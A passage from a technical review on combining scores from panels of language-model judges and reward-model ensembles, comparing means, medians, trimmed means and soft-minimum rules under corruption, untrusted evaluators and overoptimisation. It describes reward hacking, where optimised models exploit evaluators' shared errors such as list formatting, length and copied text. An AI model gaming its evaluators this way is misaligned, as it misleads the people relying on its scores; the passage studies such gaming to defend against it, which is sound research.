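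The result is different under the replacement model. With seven signals and a corruption rate of 30%, at most two scores can be corrupt, so the median is never taken over a corrupt majority. For a small panel, the best rule can therefore depend on the contamination model.

### Large panels and bounded scales

The median improves relative to the mean as signals are added, because variance shrinks but bias does not. If one score in seven is corrupt in a very large panel, the mean's bias is Δ/7 and the median's maximum bias is 0.21σ, so the median has a smaller error than the mean once Δ exceeds about 1.5σ. A trimmed mean that discards 20% from each end has a bias of 0.25σ when the corrupt scores are far above the rest, so it beats the mean once Δ exceeds about 1.8σ. In the panel of seven, by contrast, the trimmed mean overtook the mean at a much smaller Δ than the median did.

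With 10% of scores inflated and far from the truth, large-sample formulas give a mean squared error of about 0.026σ² + 1.57σ²/n for 20% trimming and 0.020σ² + 1.98σ²/n for the median, so the median has the smaller error above roughly 60 signals. Few panels of language-model judges are that large, but a developer can reach that number by drawing many noisy scores from one judge.

Adding evaluators also helps some rules more than others. If 10% of scores are inflated by 10σ, going from 7 to 70 evaluators reduces the median's error from 0.58σ² to about 0.05σ², but reduces the mean's error only from 2.41σ² to 1.14σ².

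On a scale with a maximum of K, the inflation Δ cannot exceed K − θ, where θ is the score the response deserves. If K − θ is less than 2.35σ, one inflated score in seven cannot give the mean a larger error than the trimmed mean with k = 1. For example, if a response deserves 9 out of 10 and σ is 0.5, inflation can raise a score by at most 2σ. A failed judge that returns zero would still be 18σ too low. Trimming therefore protects mainly against low scores when a response is very good, and mainly against high scores when it is very bad.

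Squared error can exaggerate the harm from a corrupted evaluator when scores are used only to rank responses. If one of seven evaluators gives every response a 10, the mean moves by (10 − θ)/7, which shrinks differences in quality by a seventh but leaves the expected order of the responses unchanged. An evaluator that inflates only some responses damages the ranking much more, since one 10σ shift moves the mean by 1.4σ and can easily put a worse response first.

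### Conditions that favour each rule

The table combines these results. It assumes honest errors that are symmetric and mostly independent.

| Conditions | Preferred rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve noise and no corruption | Mean | It has the lowest variance. |
| Small panel, with corrupt scores within about 1.5σ of the truth | Mean | Trimming adds more variance than the bias it removes. |
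| Small panel, with rare large errors in either direction | Lightly trimmed mean | It removes an isolated bad score at little cost. |
| Panel of seven, with 5% to 20% of scores far from the truth | Median, or trimmed mean with k = 2 near either end of that range | Two or more bad scores are too common for lighter trimming. |
| Large panel, with a corrupt minority far from the truth | Median | Variance is small, so the lowest maximum bias matters most. |
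| Large errors that only raise scores | Asymmetric weights that favour low ranks | The rule can discard scores only where corruption occurs. |
| Corrupt majorities are common | None | No symmetric rule can tell which group is honest. |

In the last case, changing the rule is less useful than checking a sample of responses by hand or replacing unreliable evaluators. Asymmetric weights can still help if the direction of corruption is known.

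### Choosing when the contamination rate is unknown

Using the table requires a rough estimate of ε, and past rates vary widely. Hampel cites figures for industrial data from under 1% to 20%, and one set of about 3,000 measurements in which an expert found nothing wrong. A developer can choose the rule that minimises either the expected error or the worst error over the plausible range of ε.

Suppose a developer with seven evaluators thinks there is a 90% chance that ε is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, with corrupt scores 10σ too high. Weighting the errors above by these probabilities gives expected errors of 0.51σ² for the mean, 0.29σ² for k = 1, 0.23σ² for k = 2 and 0.25σ² for the median, so k = 2 has the smallest. In the worst case, where ε is 10%, the median has the smallest error, at 0.58σ² against 0.71σ² for k = 2. If the developer thinks the 10% rate has only a 1% chance, k =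 1 has the smallest expected error, by a narrow margin.

The worst case also depends on the upper end of the plausible range. If ε could be as high as 30%, k = 2 has the smallest worst-case error in this example, instead of the median. If corrupt scores could be arbitrarily large and a corrupt majority were possible, every rule would have an unlimited worst-case error. Minimising the worst case is therefore useful only with a firm limit on the number of corrupt evaluators or on the size of their errors.

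Experience with real data supports moderate trimming as a default. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison by Stephen Stigler in which 10% trimming was often among the best rules. A later analysis was less favourable but still found that trimmed means performed well. But in a panel of seven, 10% trimming rounds down to no trimming, so a developer has to choose k directly.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate does not require choosing k, but the number of corrupt scores it withstands in a small panel depends on whether each score is also paired with itself. By Park and colleagues' formulas, it withstands two corrupt scores out of seven with these self-pairs and one without them. With three evaluators, neither version withstands even one corrupt score.

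Expected error is a suitable basis for choosing a rule when failures, such as unreadable output, occur at a steady rate unrelated to the rule, because a developer can measure that rate and average over it. It is less suitable for gaming, because training can make a rare error common if that error raises the reward. A rate measured before training may then be far too low, and the worst case within a credible limit is a safer basis for the choice.

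## Experiments with panels of language-model judges

The calculations so far mostly assume that errors are independent and follow a bell curve, but real judges' errors may do neither. Acharya and colleagues tested robust rules on scores from 13 open-weight language models, after replacing some scores with corrupt ones. The rules greatly reduced the error for some kinds of corruption and made little difference for others.

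### How often judges fail without interference

The 13 judges, which have 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, scored responses from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 responses that trained annotators had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity. UltraFeedback supplied another 1,000, which GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes. The researchers also took 100 pairs of responses from HelpSteer 3 and turned each judge's scores into a single number from −4 to 4 for the strength of its preference.

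On average, the software recorded zeros for unreadable output on 0.6% of HelpSteer 2 responses, 3.4% of HelpSteer 3 pairs and none of the UltraFeedback responses.

Acharya and colleagues also report a 33% failure rate on HelpSteer 3 for the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, but their other figures contradict this. The highest rate they show for any of the 13 judges is 16%. The 33% is the maximum for a larger pool that adds three Claude models, so it must belong to one of those three. The 13 judges together failed 44 times in 1,300 attempts, and the larger pool had 96 failures, so the Claude models account for the other 52.

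These rates are low enough for a median of three to handle if the judges fail independently. At the HelpSteer 2 rate, at least one judge in a panel of three would fail on about 1.8% of responses, and two or more would fail on about 0.01%.

### The geometric median

A judge that rates five attributes returns five numbers, which together form a vector. The simplest robust rule takes the median of each attribute separately. Acharya and colleagues instead use the geometric median, which is the point z with the smallest total distance to the judges' vectors y₁, …, y_n. It minimises

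‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_n‖,

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. With a single attribute, as in HelpSteer 3, this is the ordinary median.

With two or more attributes there is no general formula for the geometric median, so a program finds it by repeated averaging, a method known as the Weiszfeld algorithm:

1. Start from the mean of the vectors.
2. Give each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from the current estimate. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.
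3. Replace the estimate with the weighted average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate barely moves.

Suppose two honest judges score a response (3, 2) and (2, 3), and a third fails and returns (0, 0). The first estimate is the mean, (1.67, 1.67). The next three are (1.94, 1.94), (2.09, 2.09) and (2.17, 2.17), and they converge to (2.21, 2.21). By then the failed judge has about 12% of the weight, compared with a third in the mean. The median of each attribute gives (2, 2).

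If two of three judges' scores are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median of all three is guaranteed to be within 1.155r of the truth, whatever the third judge's scores are. The corresponding limit for the attribute-by-attribute median is 1.41r.

Taking the median of each attribute separately can also produce a combination that no judge would support. If three judges score a response (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), each finds one strength in it, but the three separate medians are all zero. The geometric median is (1.33, 1.33, 1.33), the same as the mean. Unlike the attribute-by-attribute median, the geometric median is always a weighted average of the judges' vectors.

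Acharya and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response that deserves (2.5, 2.5) and a corrupt judge that answers (0, 5). Both numbers are within the scale, but the pair is far from the truth. If three honest judges answer (2.4, 2.6), (2.5, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.5), the separate medians give (2.45, 2.55) and the geometric median gives (2.4, 2.6), while the mean is (1.88, 3.13). Both medians resist a single corrupt judge, so this example doesn't show the separate medians failing. The two medians differ more when honest judges disagree widely or when several judges are corrupt.

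### Results with injected corruption

The researchers formed four panels of three judges, with totals of 21, 38, 53 and 89 billion parameters. Each judge's scores for each response then had a fixed chance, from 10% to 50%, of being replaced. The researchers measured the root-mean-square error against the benchmark's own ratings.

| Replacement scores | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|
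| Heavy-tailed random numbers, centred 10 points above the true score | 4,951 against 9.2 (HelpSteer 2, 89-billion panel, 40% corrupt) |
| The lowest or highest score, chosen at random for each attribute | 1.45 against 1.18 (HelpSteer 2, 38-billion panel, 30% corrupt) |
| All zeros | Within 0.3 of each other (89-billion panel, all rates) |
| Inverted scores, so that a 4 becomes a 0 and a 3 becomes a 1 | Within 0.3 of each other (89-billion panel, all rates) |
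| None | Geometric median's error up to 6.4% higher, with a median increase of 0.9% |

The first result is the most dramatic but the least relevant to practice. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so clipping every score to that range before combining would keep either rule's error on any attribute from exceeding 4. The error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale because at least two of the three judges are corrupt for about 35% of responses at this corruption rate. The figure of 4,951 would change considerably if the experiment were repeated, because the random numbers come from a Cauchy distribution and a few of the largest dominate the average.

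The result for random extremes is more informative, since all the corrupt scores are within the scale. Here the geometric median also did better than the separate medians. Suppose a response deserves 2 on all five attributes and the one honest judge gives those scores, while two corrupt judges give each attribute 0 or 4 at random. On any one attribute, the corrupt judges agree half the time, and the separate median then equals their score. They agree on all five attributes only one time in 32. The mean squared error per attribute is 2.0 for the separate medians, 0.89 for the mean and 0.63 for the geometric median.

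Under the same 30% corruption, the geometric median of the 38-billion-parameter panel also had a smaller error than the largest single judge, Mistral-Large-3, which has 675 billion parameters and had an error of 1.55. The panel's mean had an error of 1.45, so about a quarter of the improvement came from using a panel and the rest from replacing the mean with the geometric median.

Corrupt judges that return zeros or inverted scores all give the same wrong answer, unlike those that return random extremes. If two of three judges return the same vector, the geometric median equals that vector. Suppose the honest judges agree exactly and every corrupt judge is off by the same distance Δ. At 10% corruption, the root-mean-square error is 0.20Δ for the mean and 0.17Δ for the geometric median. At 30%, it is 0.40Δ for the mean and 0.46Δ for the geometric median. These errors match the earlier result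 that, with three evaluators and large one-sided errors, the mean does better once the contamination rate exceeds one in six.

Acharya and colleagues explain the small gap differently. They say that these two kinds of corruption preserve the mean, and that this happens when the corrupt score is the midpoint of the scale. Zero is the midpoint on HelpSteer 3, where it means no preference, but on HelpSteer 2 it is the lowest possible score, so a zero lowers the average for a response that deserves 3.

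On clean data, the geometric median's root-mean-square error was typically only 0.9% higher than the mean's. In theory, with three independent judges and normally distributed noise, the ordinary median's error is 16% higher than the mean's. The difference was probably smaller here partly because the judges share much of their error, and the choice of rule has little effect on the shared part.

The researchers also ran a control in which they replaced scores with the true rating plus unbiased noise (standard deviation 0.8). As expected, the mean was slightly more accurate than both medians. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, which suggests that the artificial noise was milder than the judges' ordinary errors. The control supports the view that robust rules help against bias rather than imprecision, but it can't show which is more common in real judges.

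### Limits of the design

The most important limitation is that the corruption was random. Each replacement was independent of the other judges, whereas optimisation may find responses that fool several judges at once. Judges often share mistakes even without optimisation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. None of the four kinds of corruption consistently raises scores while keeping them within the scale, which is the error to expect from gaming. Acharya and colleagues do include a judge that always scores near the maximum, but only in a synthetic illustration.

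Changing the combining rule also does little to correct a bias that most of the panel shares. On UltraFeedback, 12 of the 13 judges overrated honesty on average, compared with GPT-4's ratings. The three judges in the 38-billion-parameter panel overrated it by averages of 0.47, 0.54 and 0.61 points. The mean and the median of these three biases are both 0.54.

Panels of three also limit which rules the experiment can compare, because trimming one score from each end leaves only the median. Acharya and colleagues tested trimmed means only on simulated judges. When they trimmed a fraction of scores equal to half the contamination rate, the trimmed mean had a permanent error larger than the geometric median's.

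The panel had three judges partly because adding a fourth hardly reduced the error, even with 30% corruption. But the median of four scores tolerates only one corrupt score, the same as the median of three. Using five judges instead of three would reduce the chance of a corrupt majority at that rate from 22% to 16%. The experiment tested no more than four judges, so it does not show whether a fifth would be worth adding.

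Panels outside such experiments can be even smaller. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on legal consultation and took the median of three judges' scores. Judges did not score models from their own company, so eight models, including the five that ranked highest, received the mean of the other two judges' scores. An error in one of those two scores moves the mean by half the error.

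Larger panels offer more protection, but two unreliable judges out of five can still shift the median. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five judges and claims that if two are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. That is guaranteed only if one of the two scores too high and the other too low. If both score too high, the result is the highest of the three reliable scores, so with reliable scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the panel would return 0.4 instead of 0.2.

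Acharya and colleagues measured how close the combined scores were to reference ratings, but did not train a model on those scores. Their uncorrupted baseline also left out the judges' natural failures. They think the most important next step is a large test that includes natural failures, on a task that uses the scores for alignment.

### A network with untrusted evaluators

In a decentralised inference network, independent operators run language models for payment, and other operators score the outputs. The combined score determines the payment, so some evaluators may have a reason to misreport. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated such a network in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, using 2,000 answers and news summaries from five language models.

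The evaluators were five small models that measure how similar an output is to a reference text, so they are simpler than the judges in the previous experiment. Tian and colleagues put the evaluators' scores on a scale from 0 to 10 and used word overlap between the output and the reference as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows how closely the scores of individual evaluators, and the combined scores of all five, correlated with this overlap before any attack.

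| Score | All outputs | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 0.754 | 0.872 | 0.519 |
| Worst single evaluator | −0.487 | −0.635 | 0.071 |
| Mean | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |
| Median | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |

The worst evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores, which pulled down the correlation of the mean. The median came close to the best single evaluator without information about which evaluator was unreliable. This result is useful evidence for robust rules because nobody had injected the error. On summaries, where the worst evaluator's scores were nearly unrelated to quality rather than reversed, the three rules differed by only about 0.03.

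Tian and colleagues then simulated four attacks, in which malicious evaluators added random noise, always raised their scores, always lowered them, or occasionally made a large change in a random direction. For each output, the network drew three of the five evaluators. Besides the three rules above, they tested a weighted mean that adjusts each evaluator's weight over time. The next table shows how much the average payment to the operators of language models changed when 80% of the evaluators were malicious.

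| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowered scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raised scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median and the trimmed mean, which are again the same rule, did worse than the mean when attackers all pushed scores in one direction. Four of the five evaluators were malicious, so every panel of three had at least two attackers, and a malicious majority moves the median further than the mean. These results therefore show how the median performs beyond its breakdown point and give little evidence of how it performs with an honest majority.

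The small changes in the first two rows are also hard to interpret because they are changes in average payment, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. Individual outputs could have received very inaccurate scores without changing these percentages much.

### Why the trust weights failed

The trust-weighted mean performed almost exactly like the ordinary mean. After each output, the network multiplied an evaluator's weight by

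1 + λ(0.5 − d),

where λ is a learning rate and d is the distance between the evaluator's score and the combined score, divided by 10. The weight also had a fixed minimum and maximum.

An evaluator therefore gained trust whenever its score was within 5 points of the combined score on a 10-point scale. Before any attack, the average d was between 0.087 and 0.101 for four of the evaluators and 0.213 for the fifth, whose scores were negatively correlated with quality. All five averages were far below 0.5, so even the worst evaluator usually gained trust. Tian and colleagues explain that many weights rose to the maximum and stayed there, and a weighted mean with equal weights is the same as the mean. In the run without attackers, a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.5 would on average have lowered the worst evaluator's weight and raised the others.

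Tian and colleagues identify a second problem that a better threshold would not solve. The network rates evaluators by their distance from a combined score that the same evaluators produce. Attackers who stay close to that score keep their influence, and if attackers are in the majority, the honest evaluators appear to deviate. Tian and colleagues suggest occasionally including tasks with more reliable supervision to check the evaluators independently. Learning weights also requires data, and *AGORA* (2026) calculates a minimum number of scored items needed for its learned weights to be more accurate than the mean.

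## What happens when a system is optimised against the combined score

Acharya and colleagues tested aggregation rules on existing responses. Training and best-of-n selection instead use the combined score to decide which responses a system produces or keeps, and this changes which errors matter. A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluators overrated it. The top score therefore tends to be too high, even if the errors average zero over all responses.

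### How selection picks out errors

Suppose eight responses all deserve a 6, and one evaluator scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4. Best-of-8 selection picks the response with the largest upward error, so the winner's score averages 6.57. If seven such evaluators score each response independently, their mean score has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the winner's mean score averages 6.22.

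Selecting the response with the highest combined score also makes corrupted scores more common among selected responses than among candidates. Suppose each of seven evaluators independently inflates its score on 10% of responses. Only about 0.3% of responses then get inflated scores from four or more evaluators. But if inflated scores lie far above honest ones, selecting the highest median will pick one of these responses whenever the candidates include one.

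| Responses drawn | Chance that the winner has a corrupt majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

The 10% contamination rate in every row applies to a response drawn at random, not to the winner, which is chosen for its high combined score. Training has a similar effect over time, because it makes tricks that earn a high reward more common.

Searching over more responses can also make the highest-scoring one worse. Suppose the evaluators score nearly every response exactly, but one in a thousand contains a trick that makes them all give it top marks. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and responses with the trick are of average quality.

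| Responses drawn | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

This rise and fall is called overoptimisation. No aggregation rule prevents it in this example, because the evaluators always agree.

### Shared error and the effective number of evaluators

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the score that evaluator j gives a response into three parts:

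r_j = q + b_j + e_j.

Here q is the response's quality, and b_j is an offset that is the same for every response to a given prompt, such as an evaluator's usual leniency. The error e_j differs between responses. With the mean, the offsets shift every candidate's score equally, so of these two terms only the errors affect which one wins.

Each error can in turn have a part c that all evaluators share and a part u_j that is specific to one evaluator. Averaging J evaluators divides the variance of the specific part by J, but leaves the shared part as it was. If every error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

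σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of evaluators:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 3 evaluators | 7 evaluators | 13 evaluators | Limit for very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 13 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Seven evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth less than two independent ones, and adding six more hardly helps. By this formula, the nine leading models that were worth about two independent votes would have an average correlation of about 0.44.

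### Why agreement does not show that scores are right

Disagreement between evaluators is an obvious warning sign, but it measures only the specific errors. If the evaluators have the same offsets, the average squared distance of their scores from the panel's mean has an expected value of

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The disagreement between evaluators and the variance of the mean's error add up to σ². For a given σ, the mean is therefore less accurate when the evaluators agree more. With four evaluators and σ = 1, independent errors produce a disagreement of 0.75 and an error variance of 0.25 in the mean. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.075 and the error variance rises to 0.925.

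Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the shared error. For any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, adding h to the quality of each response and subtracting it from every evaluator's error changes the shared error but leaves each score q + b_j + e_j the same.

For example, suppose every evaluator gives response A an 8 and response B a 6. The scores may be correct, or both responses may deserve a 7, with every evaluator overrating A by one point and underrating B by one. Determining which is true requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer, or an assumption about how the evaluators' errors arise.

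### How far search can inflate the winning score

Let z_k be the error of the panel's mean on response k, with K responses to choose from. Afrin and Shihab assume that these errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve with variance v. Formally, E[e^(λz_k)] ≤ e^(λ²v/2) for every number λ. The largest error then has the following bound:

1. For any positive λ, e^(λ·max z) is one of the K terms e^(λz_k), so it cannot exceed their sum.
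2. The expected value of e^(λ·max z) is therefore at most K·e^(λ²v/2).
3. Since λE[max z] ≤ ln E[e^(λ·max z)], it follows that E[max z] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2.
4. Choosing λ = √(2 ln K/v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives E[max z] ≤ √(2v ln K).

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the responses, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K), plus the panel's average offset. The winner can also be worse than the best response. Because the winner has the higher score, the difference in quality cannot exceed the difference between their errors. The average loss is therefore at most 2√(2v ln K).

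These bounds grow slowly with K. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles them, and quadrupling the effective number of evaluators halves them. With a correlation of 0.5, however, adding evaluators to a panel of three can never quadruple its effective number.

The next table shows results for best-of-32 selection under the simplest version of the model. Quality and each evaluator's error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the best of the 32 responses has an average quality of 2.07.

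| Panel | v | Winner's average quality | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Seven, correlation 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.94 |
| Seven, independent | 0.14 | 1.94 | 0.28 |

In this model, more search always improves the winner, but it also increases the overstatement. Quality fell in the earlier example because a rare trick produced errors much larger than the usual differences in quality. Rare errors also make the bound much weaker. If an error of fixed size occurs in one response in a thousand, v has to be about 72 times the error's variance.

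Besides a fixed set of candidates, the bounds cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the condition on the errors still holds given everything the search has found so far. Training can violate this condition, because once a model has learned where the evaluators go wrong, their errors on its responses no longer average zero.

### Why the median and trimmed mean keep a shared error

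If every evaluator makes the same error c on a response, the scores are q + c + u_j. Because the mean, the median, trimmed means and the minimum are all shift-equivariant, each rule T gives

T(scores) = q + c + T(u₁, …, u_J),

so the choice of rule affects only the specific errors.

Correlation between the evaluators' errors also makes the choice of rule less important on clean data. For seven evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 and σ = 1, the error variance is 0.571 for the mean and 0.605 for the median. The median's variance is 6% higher, compared with 47% higher if the errors are independent.

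The median works as long as the evaluators that share an error are a minority. When they are the majority, it can do worse than the mean, as it did under the one-sided attacks in the simulated inference network.

The rule also determines how many evaluators the system has to fool to gain a much higher combined score. With the mean, fooling one evaluator badly can be enough. With the median of seven, the system has to fool four, and with the minimum it has to fool all seven. The median protects against weaknesses peculiar to one evaluator, but optimisation can still exploit weaknesses that most of the panel shares.

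### Tests of the theory

Afrin and Shihab first checked their bounds in a simulation with normally distributed errors. They ran 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts for each, and no average exceeded its bound. The overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound and the loss of quality at most 12% of its bound, so the bound on lost quality is very loose in these cases.

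Two small language models then wrote up to 32 responses per prompt, and panels of one, two or four reward models scored the responses. The panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, on a standardised scale. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

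These figures use another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a reference look exactly like an error that all the evaluators share, so 1.5 may be too low. Two references with independent errors would solve the problem, because the covariance between the two sets of measured errors excludes each reference's own noise. But independent references are hard to find. When the researchers compared two reward models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

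In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. At least one of the 32 was correct for 44 problems. The mean of five reward models' scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and weights based on the errors' covariance each did so for 13, and the best single reward model for 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules, and the researchers did not test the median or trimmed means. Compared with the average single reward model, though, the panel of five picked significantly more correct answers, and its scores overstated the quality of its picks less.

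### Early experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic experiments on combining reward models under optimisation, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

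Researchers optimised a language model against three combined scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, quality eventually declined under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

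Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the minimum score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. When the labels were noisy, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training against the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests training against the mean exploited errors that the five models did not share.

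Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They grouped the resulting 25 reward models into ensembles of five, whose members either had different pretraining seeds or shared the same pretraining and had different fine-tuning seeds.

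Eisenstein and colleagues also had to address a problem that affects the median but not the mean. Preference data determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so each reward model can add an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose three reward models add −5, 0 and +5, and their scores otherwise differ by less than 5. The median is then always the second model's score and the minimum is always the first's, so in each case the other two models have no influence. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that keeps scores centred near zero.

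The table gives results for the largest reward models, which have 3 billion parameters. It shows how often an even larger reward model gave the selected response a higher score than one from the original language model. The researchers drew 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies per prompt.

| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
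|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model achieved 85.3% for summaries and 77.9% for dialogue. Combining scores by their median gave results 0.6 to 1.8 points lower than using their mean. For summaries, switching to reward models with different pretraining helped more than any change to the rule for combining scores.

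These reward models also show how selection picks out errors. When one of them chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining gave that summary an average of 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave it 2.35. Without selection, all three averages were 0.67.

In reinforcement learning, neither the mean nor the median was consistently better. With the largest reward models and the weakest penalty for moving away from the original model, final summary quality was 2.43 for the median and 2.37 for the mean when the reward models differed in pretraining. When they shared the same pretraining, the mean scored higher, at 2.36 against 2.21. With the smallest reward models, neither method prevented overoptimisation. Even with different pretraining, final quality was −0.82 for the mean and −0.87 for the median, compared with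 about −0.35 for both under a penalty ten times as strong.

All members of an ensemble also rewarded some of the same tricks. In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are very different from their training data, so the models disagree little where their scores are least reliable.

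### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules that Coste and colleagues tested from a single formula. In this formula, an imagined adversary reweights the evaluators to make the score as low as possible, but is penalised for moving away from equal weights.

For n evaluators with scores r_i, the adversary chooses weights w_i that sum to one and minimise

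Σ w_i r_i + β Σ w_i ln(n·w_i).

The second sum is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. It is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become less so. The constant β sets the price of changing them. The solution takes three steps:

1. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one evaluator to another cannot change the total, so r_i + β ln(n·w_i) must be the same for every evaluator.
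2. The weights are therefore proportional to e^(−r_i/β), and low scores get more weight.
3. Putting these weights back into the expression gives −β ln of the average of e^(−r_i/β).

In general form, with E for the average over possible rewards r, the combined score is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)].

If β is very large, changing the weights is too expensive, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, the formula expands to

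μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards and κ₃ measures their skew. For a bell curve, all the terms after the second are zero, and what remains is the variance penalty with a coefficient of 1/(2β).

The approximation can fail badly if the scores do not follow a bell curve. The table applies both versions to the seven-evaluator example, in which one score is a corrupt 10, the mean is 6.53 and the minimum is 5.4.

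| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.43 | 6.42 |
| 1 | 6.04 | 5.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.59 | −4.04 |

The full formula always stays between the minimum and the mean, while the variance-penalised score can fall below every score in the panel. It can also fall when one evaluator's score rises, if that score is already more than β above the mean. Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too pessimistic, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five reward models and bell-curve noise, the typical error is about 71%.

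The median is not a special case of this formula, because the formula's result is at most the mean for any β, and the median can be higher. For the scores 2, 6 and 7, the mean is 5 and the median is 6. The formula guards against scores that are too high, so a score that is too low can greatly distort the result. If the seventh evaluator in the example fails and returns 0 instead of 10, the formula with β = 1 gives 1.93, while the median is 5.9.

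None of these rules detects an error that all evaluators share. If every evaluator wrongly gives a response a 9, the adversary can't change the combined score by reweighting them, so the score stays at 9 for every β.

Taking the minimum can also be too cautious. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue that optimising only for the worst case often gives consistently mediocre results, and that the outcome depends heavily on which reward models are in the ensemble. Their objective is a weighted average of the performance under the reward model that seems most reliable and the worst performance under any member of the ensemble.

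### Weaker optimisation

Another way to limit the damage is to optimise less strongly. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty equal to λ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. If training reaches the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. An error of size N in a response's reward therefore multiplies its probability relative to other responses by e^(N/λ). If the evaluators overrate a response by one point, this factor is 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

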